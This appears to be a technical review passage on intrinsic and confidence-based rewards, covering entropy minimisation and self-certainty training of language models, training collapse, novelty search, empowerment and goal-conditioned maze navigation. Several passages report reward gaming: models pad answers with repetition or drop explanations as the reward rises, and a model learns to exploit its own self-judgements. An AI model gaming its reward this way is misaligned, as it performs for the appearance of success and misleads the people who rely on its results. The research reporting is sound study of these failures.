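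$$r(x,y)=\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(U\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big).$$

If a model with a vocabulary of four tokens gives each token equal probability, entropy is 1.39 nats and self-certainty is 0. If one token has probability 0.97 and the others 0.01 each, entropy falls to 0.17 and self-certainty rises to 2.08. Both rewards are intrinsic because they depend only on the model's own probabilities.

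Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the first idea in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. They lowered a model's entropy by fine-tuning it on its own unlabelled outputs, by reinforcement learning with negative entropy as the only reward, and by adjusting its probabilities as it generated text, without training. With the reinforcement learning method, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model matched or beat versions trained by standard methods on 60,000 labelled examples. They report that adjusting probabilities without training let a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model match or beat GPT-4o, a leading model of 2024, on the scientific programming test SciCode.

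Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, used self-certainty. Their method, Intuitor, draws seven solutions to each problem and makes those with above-average self-certainty more likely. They trained on 7,500 maths problems and compared the result with training on verified answers, and with a reward for agreeing with the most common of the model's own answers. These are the percentages correct for a model with 3 billion parameters:

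| Training reward | GSM8K (maths) | MATH500 (maths) | LiveCodeBench (programming) | CRUXEval-O (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Verified answer | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Most common answer | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Self-certainty | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In maths, models rewarded for self-certainty came within four points of those rewarded for verified answers. They did better in programming, which the training did not include. Zhao and colleagues suggest that self-certainty transfers better because it rewards the whole solution, not only the final answer.

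### What the early gains show

Some of the improvement probably comes from tidier output rather than a better ability to find the right answer. Zhao and colleagues' smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters, initially produced repetitive text, and its score on MATH500 rose from 9 to 53 per cent. *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning* (2025) reports very large gains for specialised maths models that had scored near zero because they didn't follow instructions. It also reports gains in models that already followed instructions well, so tidier output cannot explain all of the improvement.

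*One-shot Entropy Minimization for Language Model Reasoning* reports substantial gains in maths, logic and programming after only about ten updates on one unlabelled example. The researchers trained their own 7-billion-parameter model from scratch on data cleaned of test questions, so memorised answers are unlikely to explain the gains. One unlabelled example can hardly teach a model mathematics, so the training must mostly draw out abilities the model already had.

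Maximising entropy can also improve performance. In *Entropy Maximization Alone Can Improve LLM Reasoning Performance*, Wang discusses an experiment in which a Qwen maths model was trained with a term that encourages entropy and no reward for correct answers. Its score on MATH500 rose by 27.4 per cent. A gain from minimising entropy is therefore, by itself, weak evidence that a model tends to be more certain when its answers are correct.

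### Rise, then collapse

Longer training usually undoes the gains. In *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, He, Zuo and colleagues (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 17,000 maths problems and rewarded it for agreeing with the majority of its own answers. At first, the model matched or beat a copy trained on verified answers. Later, its accuracy on competition problems fell even as the reward kept rising. They varied four training settings across five certainty rewards, and the model eventually got worse under nearly every combination. Even the most stable settings failed after about 1,000 updates.

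The rewards failed in different ways. Rewarding the probability of the whole solution favours short solutions, because that probability is a product of token probabilities, and the model stopped including explanations. Rewarding low average entropy led the model to pad its solutions with repetition, because repeated words are predictable. Self-certainty and majority voting declined more slowly. *M-GRPO* (2025) reports that drawing more answers per problem makes the collapse worse.

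He and colleagues explain both the gains and the losses by sharpening. Let $p$ be the probability of the answer that currently wins the vote, and let $\beta$ be the weight of a penalty for departing from the present policy. The best policy for that vote gives the winning answer the probability

$$p^*=\frac{p\,e^{1/\beta}}{p\,e^{1/\beta}+1-p}.$$

With $\beta=1$, an answer that starts at 40 per cent would go to 64, 83 and 93 per cent in three full updates. Real updates go only part of the way, but as long as the same answer keeps winning, its probability approaches 1. Similarly, an agent at the junction of the example maze would end up always taking the exit door if it began by taking it 60 per cent of the time, but would never leave if it began at 40 per cent.

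A language model's information about the endpoint comes from earlier training, which made some answers more likely than others. On this view, rewarding certainty helps only where the model's most confident answers are already mostly right.

### Testing the explanation

The explanation fits the results on single problems well. He and colleagues trained the model separately on each of 25 problems with an entropy reward. On 22 of them, training only strengthened the model's first preference, right or wrong. Two answers changed from wrong to right, and in both cases the sample with the highest reward had usually been correct. One changed from right to wrong, and there the highest-reward sample had alternated between correct and incorrect answers.

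The explanation accounts less well for what the model learns about other problems. He et al. trained the model on six problems, one at a time, where its most confident answer was usually wrong. Its answers to two problems outside the training set still changed from wrong to right. They then trained on 32 problems for which the majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was wrong on all 32, yet scores on two maths competitions had improved. The researchers reply that the model may have been more confident in correct answers on the new problems. If so, the explanation still holds, but accuracy on the training problems doesn't predict whether training will help.

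The number of training problems also matters, and sharpening alone does not explain why. With the same number of updates, training on 32 or 128 randomly chosen problems was stable, while training on 512 or more led to collapse. All the problems came from the same collection, so the share of confident answers that were right should have been similar regardless of how many were used.

Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, offers a reason. Suppose each of $N$ problems has two possible answers, and the model's preference between them on problem $i$ is

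$$z_i=u_i+\lambda v.$$

Here $z_i$ is the log of the odds, $u_i$ affects only that problem, and $v$ affects all of them, like a general liking for short answers or for a particular number. The constant $\lambda$ sets how strongly. If the model votes with three samples, and $p$ is the probability of the first answer, the average push towards that answer is

$$F(z)=p(1-p)(2p-1).$$

This is positive when $p$ is above one half, so each problem moves towards the answer it already favours. At learning rate $\eta$, the combined movement is

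$$\dot z_i=\frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i)+\eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle,$$

where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average push over all the problems. Each problem gets only a share $1/N$ of the training, so the first term shrinks as problems are added. The second doesn't, because every problem moves $v$.

If half the problems lean each way, the pushes on $v$ cancel. But a small imbalance grows while the model is undecided, with $p$ between 0.21 and 0.79. The more problems there are, the longer each takes to leave this range, and the longer the imbalance has to grow. Eventually it overturns the minority, and the model gives the same answer to everything. In Ding's simulations, this happens above roughly

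$$N_c\approx\frac{2.6}{\lambda^2\ln\big(F^\star/F(a)\big)},$$

where $F^\star=0.096$ is the largest possible push and $F(a)$ is the push at the start. With $\lambda=0.1$, chosen only for illustration, a model that begins 62 per cent sure of each answer collapses above about 500 problems. One that begins 73 per cent sure can handle about 4,500, and one that begins more than 79 per cent sure never collapses.

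This formula does not depend on whether the answers are right, so a confidently wrong model would stay wrong on each problem, but it would not start giving the same answer to all of them.

Ding tested the mechanism in a small language-model-style network. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely, and restoring it brought collapse back. This is good evidence that the shared direction causes collapse, but the theory's predictions for individual runs, based on the network's initial state, were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding the model for an even overall mix of answers stopped it from settling on one answer, but the instability moved to another shared direction and accuracy still suffered.

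Other explanations focus on the text that models produce. Zhang et al. (2025), as cited by He et al., attribute the early gains to learning the right output format, and the later decline to losing the uncertain transitional words that help the model reason. He et al. object that this explanation cannot predict which models will fail. Among the Qwen and Llama models they compared, the untuned versions started with higher entropy than the fine-tuned ones but were less accurate and collapsed sooner.

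The claim about confident answers therefore holds for individual training problems, but it is a poor predictor of whether a whole training run will succeed. That also depends on what the model carries over from one problem to others and on how many problems it trains on at once.

A model that can check its own work need not rely on confidence. He et al. tested this with arithmetic puzzles in which the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model did much better when its reward was its own judgement of whether its expressions reached the target than when it was given an entropy reward. The judgements became less accurate around update 200, as the model learned to exploit them, but then recovered while the true success rate kept rising. The target is part of the question, so the model receives a description of the endpoint without being given the answer.

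## Adding a goal or a reward, and when a reward misleads

A designer who wants an agent to reach a particular exit has to give it some information about that exit. The table compares four ways to do this.

| What the designer adds | Information it contains | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| A reward only at the exit | A test that recognises the exit | The agent gets no guidance until it finds the exit by chance |
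| A reward for getting closer | The exit's location and a measure of distance | A dead end near the exit looks like success |
| The exit as a goal state | An example of what the agent observes at the exit | The agent may misjudge which states lead there, or fail to stay |
| An exit reward plus an intrinsic bonus | The test, a type of bonus and a weight | The bonus can outweigh the exit or lead somewhere else |

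### A reward only at the exit

A reward of +1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else cannot mislead the agent about where the exit is. In the example maze the reward is also easy to find, because a random walker reaches the exit on half its runs. If the agent had to pass twenty such junctions in a row, each with one door that leads onwards and one that leads into a room it cannot leave, a random walker would reach the exit about once in a million runs and score zero on all the others.

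Liu, Tang and Eysenbach (2024), in *A Single Goal is All You Need*, ran a random policy in a spiral maze for 400,000 episodes, and it never reached the goal. Soft actor-critic rarely reached it when the only reward was 1 for being near the goal. It also rarely succeeded with a common remedy, which is to relabel past runs so that the agent treats places it reached as if they had been its goals.

### A reward for getting closer

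A distance-based reward gives the agent feedback on every run, but the feedback can be wrong. Suppose the exit in variant A lies just behind one wall of the room, and after each move the agent loses a point for every unit of straight-line distance to the exit. The centre of the room is two units from the exit. From there the agent can walk to the wall, one unit from the exit, and push against it forever. At $\gamma=0.9$ it loses 11 points in total by doing this. If the five corridor cells are 4, 4, 3, 2 and 1 units from the exit, it loses 12.1 points by walking out, so even an agent with a perfect map stays in the room. At $\gamma=0.99$, the agent loses 101 points by staying and 13.8 by leaving, so it leaves.

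A longer horizon helps only if the agent already knows that the corridor leads out. An agent that has no map and learns by small improvements can get stuck at the wall however long its horizon is, because it would have to do worse for a while before it could do better.

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested this problem with a simulated robot in two mazes whose dead ends lead close to the goal. Each small neural network steered the robot for one run, and an evolutionary algorithm then copied and altered the networks with the best scores. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to obstacles and four that detected the direction of the goal.

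One version of the algorithm gave a network a higher score the closer the robot finished to the goal in a straight line. Another version, called novelty search, ignored the goal and scored a network by how far the robot finished from where other robots had finished:

$$\rho(x)=\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\operatorname{dist}(x,\mu_i).$$

Here $x$ is the robot's final position, and $\mu_1,\dots,\mu_k$ are the $k$ nearest final positions of other robots. The algorithm looks for these neighbors in the current population and an archive of positions that were unusually novel when a robot first finished there. The distance is squared. Novelty search scores a whole run by its final position, unlike a count bonus, which rewards an agent for each place it passes through.

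A third version chose networks at random, as a control. All three used the same settings, and each search could test up to 250,000 networks. A run counted as a solution if the robot finished within five units of the goal. The table shows how many searches found a solution.

| Maze | Novelty | Distance to the goal | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
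| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

In the medium maze, the distance score was useful but slow, needing 56,334 tests on average compared with 18,274 for novelty search. In the hard maze, it did no better than choosing networks at random, while novelty search took 35,109 tests on average when it succeeded. The final positions piled up in the dead ends under the distance score but spread over the whole maze under the novelty score.

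### Why novelty won

The distance score failed because the robot had to move through low-scoring parts of the hard maze before it could reach the goal. The length of the robot's route to the goal would have been a better measure of progress, but the designer needs a map of the maze to compute it. The experiment therefore compares novelty with one misleading reward. It doesn't show that novelty beats rewards in general, and Lehman and Stanley themselves warn against that reading.

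Novelty search also benefited from the outer walls. They limited where a robot could finish, so to finish somewhere new it had to get better at steering around obstacles. When the researchers removed two of the walls, a robot could score well by driving out into empty space and stopping somewhere slightly different each time. Novelty search then solved the maze in 5 per cent of its attempts, not significantly more often than the distance score did. Variant B's field would cause a similar problem if the task were to finish exactly on the exit cell, since it offers hundreds of other new places to stop.

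The way the researchers described a run made little difference as long as the description kept distant places apart. Novelty search worked about as well when they recorded 200 positions per run instead of only the last. It still solved the hard maze consistently when the description distinguished only the four quarters of the map. But when they described each run only by its distance from the goal, it solved the maze in 11 of 40 attempts. Two robots equally far from the goal on opposite sides then counted as the same, so a run that finished in a dead end could make a useful new position look familiar.

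Novelty search used some information about the goal. The robot had a compass pointing to it, and the researchers measured novelty by the robot's final position, which also determined success. Most importantly, a separate check compared every run with the goal and stopped the search when one succeeded. Without this check, the algorithm would not have preserved the successful network and would have gone on producing robots that finished elsewhere. With it, the search produced a network that typically drove the robot straight through the maze to the goal and stopped there.

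A reward can also mislead outside mazes. In a second experiment, a two-legged robot had 15 seconds to walk as far as possible. A score for distance travelled can favour a robot that falls a long way forwards over one that has begun to take unsteady steps. Over 50 attempts, the best walkers from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, compared with 2.88 metres for the distance score. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an explicit objective to refine it, because novelty search does not reward improving a solution once it has found one.

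### Adding a bonus to the exit reward

A designer can also keep the exit reward and add an intrinsic bonus to help the agent find it. *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (Massari, Biehl and colleagues, 2021) compares two such bonuses in small grid worlds. The agent sees only the area around it and receives a reward of 1 for completing the task.

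The first bonus rewards novelty. A neural network learns to compress and reconstruct what the agent sees, and the bonus is the network's error. The second bonus roughly measures one-step empowerment. One network predicts the next view from the present view, another predicts it from the present view and the agent's action, and the bonus is the difference between their errors.

The table shows how many steps an agent needed, averaged over ten training runs, before it completed eight episodes in a row. The researchers counted a run that never succeeded as 10 million steps.

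| Task | No bonus | Novelty bonus | Empowerment bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go through three connected rooms to a goal | 6,700,000 | 330,000 | 670,000 |
| Find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal | 2,800,000 | 1,200,000 | 2,700,000 |
| Fetch a key and use it to reach a ball | 250,000 | 280,000 | 210,000 |

In the three rooms, both bonuses made a very large difference. In the second task, none of the differences was statistically significant, although the novelty bonus came out ahead when the researchers left out one unusual run. In the third task, only the empowerment bonus helped, and the gain was modest. The researchers tuned the settings separately for each task. So a designer with a new maze could not tell in advance which bonus to add, or whether either would help.

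The weight of the bonus matters most when the bonus never fades. Suppose an agent following the maximum occupancy principle (MOP) also receives a one-off reward $R$ for entering the exit in variant A, where the corridor takes five moves and $\gamma=0.9$. The room door is worth 12.5 nats and the exit door is worth $0.59R$.

| Reward for entering the exit | Probability of the exit door |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.000004 |
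| 1 | 0.000007 |
| 10 | 0.001 |
| 20 | 0.34 |
| 30 | 0.995 |

A reward of 1 makes almost no difference, and the agent starts to prefer the exit only when the reward reaches about 21. With a corridor of 20 moves, the reward would have to be about 103, so a designer who doesn't know the corridor's length can only guess how large to make the reward.

A count bonus doesn't have this problem in the long run. In the earlier example with 36 steps per run, the total bonus available in the room falls below 1 after about 324 runs there, so an exit reward of 1 outweighs it on every later run. If the goal is fixed, this is a good reason to prefer a bonus that fades, although the agent may spend a long time pursuing the bonus first.

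Entropy can also suggest places to aim for on the way to the reward. In *Goal Discovery with Causal Capacity for Efficient Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2025) collect data with a random policy and measure the entropy of the next state from each place. They choose high-entropy places, such as crossroads, as intermediate goals, and report higher success rates than earlier methods in simulated mazes and buildings. In the example maze, however, every cell of the room has more entropy than the junction, so the method would rank the room above the place where the agent makes its only important choice. Unlike empowerment, the method would also rank a place highly if the agent moves at random there regardless of the action it chooses.

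### Goal-directed empowerment

Instead of adding a bonus to a reward, Catenacci Volpi and Polani, in *Goal-Directed Empowerment*, build the goal into the definition of empowerment. They still look for the greatest control the agent could have over where it ends up after $h$ moves, but they count only ways of acting that make enough progress:

$$\max_{p(a_1,\dots,a_h)} I(A_1,\dots,A_h;\,S_h\mid s)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}\big[Q(s,A_1,\dots,A_h)\big]\geq \bar Q_s.$$

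The agent receives −1 for every step until it reaches the goal. $Q$ is the agent's expected total reward if it carries out the action sequence and then takes the best route to the goal. The threshold $\bar Q_s$ sets how much progress is enough in state $s$.

The calculation adapts the Blahut–Arimoto algorithm. In each round, it multiplies the probability of an action sequence by

$$\exp\big(I(a_1,\dots,a_h)+\mu\,Q(s,a_1,\dots,a_h)\big),$$

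where $I(a_1,\dots,a_h)$ measures how distinctive the sequence's outcomes are, and $\mu$ is the weight on progress. It then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. If every sequence leads to a different cell, one that costs two steps more than the best ends up with 61 per cent of the best one's probability at $\mu=0.25$. At $\mu=128$ it has practically none. The agent moves to the neighbouring state with the best combination of control and progress.

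In a 9 by 9 grid where one move in five slips sideways, an agent with $\mu=0$ ignored the goal and averaged 1.93 bits of two-step empowerment. At $\mu=128$ it followed the shortest routes, and its goal-directed empowerment was close to zero in most cells because almost any other action would have reduced its reward too much. At $\mu=0.25$ it always reached the goal but went through open areas where it could.

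A second grid had a narrow tunnel on the shortest route to the goal, and all the other routes were much longer. The agent looked four moves ahead:

| Weight on progress, $\mu$ | What the agent did |
|---|---|
| 0.03 | Stopped at the entrance to the tunnel |
| 0.04 | Stopped one cell inside |
| 0.17 | Went through and reached the goal |

Catenacci Volpi and Polani compare the first two agents to someone who waits because a better opportunity may come along. The formula also suggests a less favorable explanation. $Q$ is calculated as if the agent will take the best route after the moves it is considering, so waiting one more step appears to lose only one point. The agent repeats this calculation at every step, so it can put off the journey forever.

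The agent can't delay in this way in the example maze. If the goal is the exit, the agent can never reach it from the room, so the penalty for entering the room has no limit. With any positive $\mu$, the agent goes through the exit door, and it then can't stop in the corridor.

Keeping options open has a clearer benefit if the goal might change. In another grid, an agent started towards one goal, and after five to eight steps the goal moved to a random place. An agent with $\mu=0.03$ had taken a longer, more open route around a tunnel. After the change, it did no worse than an agent that had taken the shortest route, and perhaps slightly better. This is a small benefit for a longer route, especially since the comparison counted only the steps after the goal moved and left out the extra steps of the detour.

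The agent also avoids places where it has little control. In a grid with two goals, one route crossed cells with an extra penalty and the other crossed cells where the agent often slipped. At $\mu=10.2$ the agent chose the slippery route, which had the higher expected reward, but at $\mu=6.7$ it took the penalized route to avoid slipping. In both cases it first walked up the middle of the grid and chose between the goals only when it had to.

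### The goal state alone

In goal-conditioned learning, the designer can give the agent a state to reach, such as a position in the maze, instead of a reward function. The agent learns from its own runs which states tend to follow which, and uses this to choose actions that lead to the goal.

The method that Liu and colleagues use, contrastive reinforcement learning, trains two neural networks. One turns a state and action into a list of numbers $\phi(s,a)$, and the other turns a possible later state into a list $\psi(s_f)$. Training raises the value of

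$$\ln\frac{\exp\big(\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f^{(1)})\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp\big(\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f^{(j)})\big)},$$

where $s_f^{(1)}$ really did come later in the same run and the other states come from the agent's stored experience at random. The networks thus learn to pick out the true later state. After enough training,

$$\phi(s,a)^\top\psi(s_f)=\ln p(s_f\mid s,a)-\ln p(s_f).$$

If the exit makes up 40 per cent of the states that follow the exit door but only 20 per cent of states overall, the result is $\ln(0.4/0.2) = \ln 2$, or about 0.69. The policy chooses actions with a high value for the goal state.

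This method aims to maximise the discounted share of time the agent spends at the goal. Liu and colleagues describe it as learning without rewards, and nobody writes a reward function. As they point out, though, in a maze made of cells this aim is equivalent to an extrinsic reward of 1 for every step at the goal. In the example maze, an agent that has learned which door leads to the exit therefore goes to the exit and stays there, even in variant B.

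### Exploring with a single distant goal

An agent that has never reached the goal has no data about what leads to it. The usual solution is to let it practise on easier goals first. Liu and colleagues instead gave the agent only the difficult goal on every run, and were surprised at how well this worked. The agent first reached the goal after an average of 11,724 attempts in the spiral maze, and after between 3,197 and 15,895 attempts in three tasks with a robot arm. Agents that practised on a range of easier goals did worse in all four tasks. Soft actor-critic rarely reached the goal even with a reward for progress, measured in the spiral by distance to the goal.

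The method no longer explored effectively when the researchers replaced $\phi$ and $\psi$ with a single network that took the state, action and goal together as input.

Bastankhah, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL*, offer an explanation. If $\phi(s,a)$ matches the average of $\psi$ over the states that follow, then choosing actions for the goal $g$ is equivalent to maximising

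$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,\psi(s_t)^\top\psi(g)\right].$$

The agent behaves as if it received a reward for being in states that its network represents as similar to the goal. At first the network barely distinguishes between states, so it represents every place as similar to the goal. As the agent explores an area, the network has to learn the differences between the states there. Features that all these states share with the goal don't help distinguish them, and the researchers prove that, under simplifying assumptions, training removes those features from the representation. The explored places then no longer resemble the goal, so the agent moves on.

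Until it finds the goal, the agent behaves much like one with a novelty bonus. A novelty bonus at the goal would then fade with each visit, but here the states on a successful route start to look more like the goal, so the agent takes that route again. Bastankhah and colleagues also built a simple version without neural networks, which showed the same pattern in a four-room maze.

The method still depends on the agent being able to reach the goal. When Liu and colleagues gave an agent an impossible goal in a maze, the agent seemed to head towards it and then got stuck, leaving much of the maze unexplored.

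### Very deep networks

A network that has not learned the layout of a maze can mislead an agent in the same way as a distance reward. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) includes a test in a maze where a simulated ant must first walk away from the goal to get around a wall. A 4-layer network gave high values to places close to the goal in a straight line, even though the wall was in the way, while a 64-layer network gave high values along the route around it.

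Both networks used contrastive learning with no demonstrations. The table shows how many of 1,000 steps the robot spent near the goal:

| Maze | 4 layers | 64 layers |
|---|---|---|
| Ant, U4 | 11.4 | 286 |
| Ant, U5 | 1.0 | 61 |
| Ant, Big | 61 | 441 |
| Ant, Hardest | 215 | 387 |
| Humanoid, U | 3.2 | 159 |
| Humanoid, Big | 0.06 | 59 |

These scores count the steps a robot spends at the goal, not how often it gets there. A robot that takes 600 steps to arrive and then stays scores 400, the same as one that arrives quickly but falls over 400 steps later. Even so, the gain from 11 steps to 286 is large enough to suggest that the deeper network solved a problem the shallow one did not.

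Wang and colleagues tested whether deeper networks collect better data or make better use of it. They let one network control the robot while two others, one deep and one shallow, learned from the same data. When the controlling network was deep, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When it was shallow and explored poorly, both learners did badly. Depth therefore improved both data collection and learning, but a deep network could not compensate for missing data from parts of the maze the robot had not visited.

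The extra depth slowed training, which took about 11 hours instead of 2 in the first maze. It also produced some unexpected solutions. With 256 layers, for example, the humanoid learned to throw itself over a wall it was supposed to walk around, which the goal state did not rule out.

### Reaching the goal and staying there

*Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures of success. The success rate is the share of runs in which the agent reaches the goal at least once, and goal occupancy is the number of steps it spends at the goal. These correspond to the first two senses of solving a maze, passing through the exit and stopping there.

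The two can differ a lot for a body with momentum. If an agent learns only to minimise its arrival time, it has no reason to slow down. A simulated humanoid trained this way lunged at the target and fell over when it got there. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues changed the objective so that the agent counts as having arrived only after it has been at the goal for several steps in a row.

Their method estimates the probability $h(t)$ that the agent arrives at step $t$, given that it hasn't arrived before. The probability that it still hasn't arrived after step $t$ is

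$$\Pr(T>t)=\prod_{j=0}^{t}\big(1-h(j)\big),$$

and the agent tries to keep the discounted sum of these probabilities low. If $h$ is 0.5 at every step, for example, the agent has a 12.5 per cent chance of still being on its way after three steps. A run that ends before the agent arrives is also informative, because it shows that the journey takes longer than that. On long journeys where the robot can move stably, the method spent two to eight times as long at the goal as contrastive learning did with deeper networks. In the U4 ant maze, the original version without the waiting requirement already did well on both measures, so the requirement matters mainly for less stable bodies.

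*Arrive and Survive* (2026) describes another problem, caused by falling. Contrastive learning treats later states in a run as evidence of where an action leads, even if the run ended in a fall moments afterwards. It can therefore rate an action very highly for carrying a robot towards the goal just before the robot falls. The paper gives the agent one extra bit of information, which indicates whether the run ended in failure. Across twelve tasks where failure was common, this improved both survival and goal reaching. With this method, the designer specifies the goal directly but still has to specify that falling is bad, whereas under MOP the terminal states supply that information.

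*Learning Multiple Timescales for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports success rates for agents that learn to navigate mazes from recorded runs. Its method, GITA, reached the goal in giant mazes 82 per cent of the time with a simple moving point, 79 per cent with an ant and 90 per cent with a humanoid. The ant's rate dropped to 42 per cent when it had to combine pieces of shorter recorded runs into a complete route. The agents don't have to explore because they learn from recordings, so these figures don't show how well they would find the goal by themselves.

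### The example maze under each criterion

The table below compares the criteria in the example maze when the corridor is five moves long. Each number is the probability of taking the exit door. The last column covers only variant B, because no agent can leave variant A's exit. The state-visitation figures are for a very long horizon and 900 cells in the exit and field together. The distance-penalty results are for an exit just behind the room's wall.

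| Criterion | Variant A | Variant B | Stays at the exit in B? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random walk | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Causal entropic force | Room | Exit if it counts at least 12 moves after the door | No |
| MOP, $\gamma=0.9$ | 0.000004 | 0.31 | No |
| MOP, $\gamma=0.99$ | Almost 0 | Above 0.999 | No |
| Entropy relative to an even choice | 0.50 | 0.50 | No |
| Greedy empowerment | Room | Exit if it looks at least 7 moves ahead | No |
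| State-visitation entropy | 0.10 | 0.99 | No |
| Count bonus | About one run in ten | Exit until much of the field is familiar | No |
| Information gain, only the exit unknown | Exit once, then no preference | Exit once, then no preference | No |
| Minimising surprise, quiet room | Room | Room | Never arrives |
| Minimising surprise, windy room | Exit | Exit | Yes |
| Distance penalty, $\gamma=0.9$ | Room | Room | Never arrives |
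| Distance penalty, $\gamma=0.99$ | Exit | Exit | Yes |
| Reward for entering the exit | 1 | 1 | No |
| Reward for every step at the exit, or the exit as goal state | 1 | 1 | Yes |
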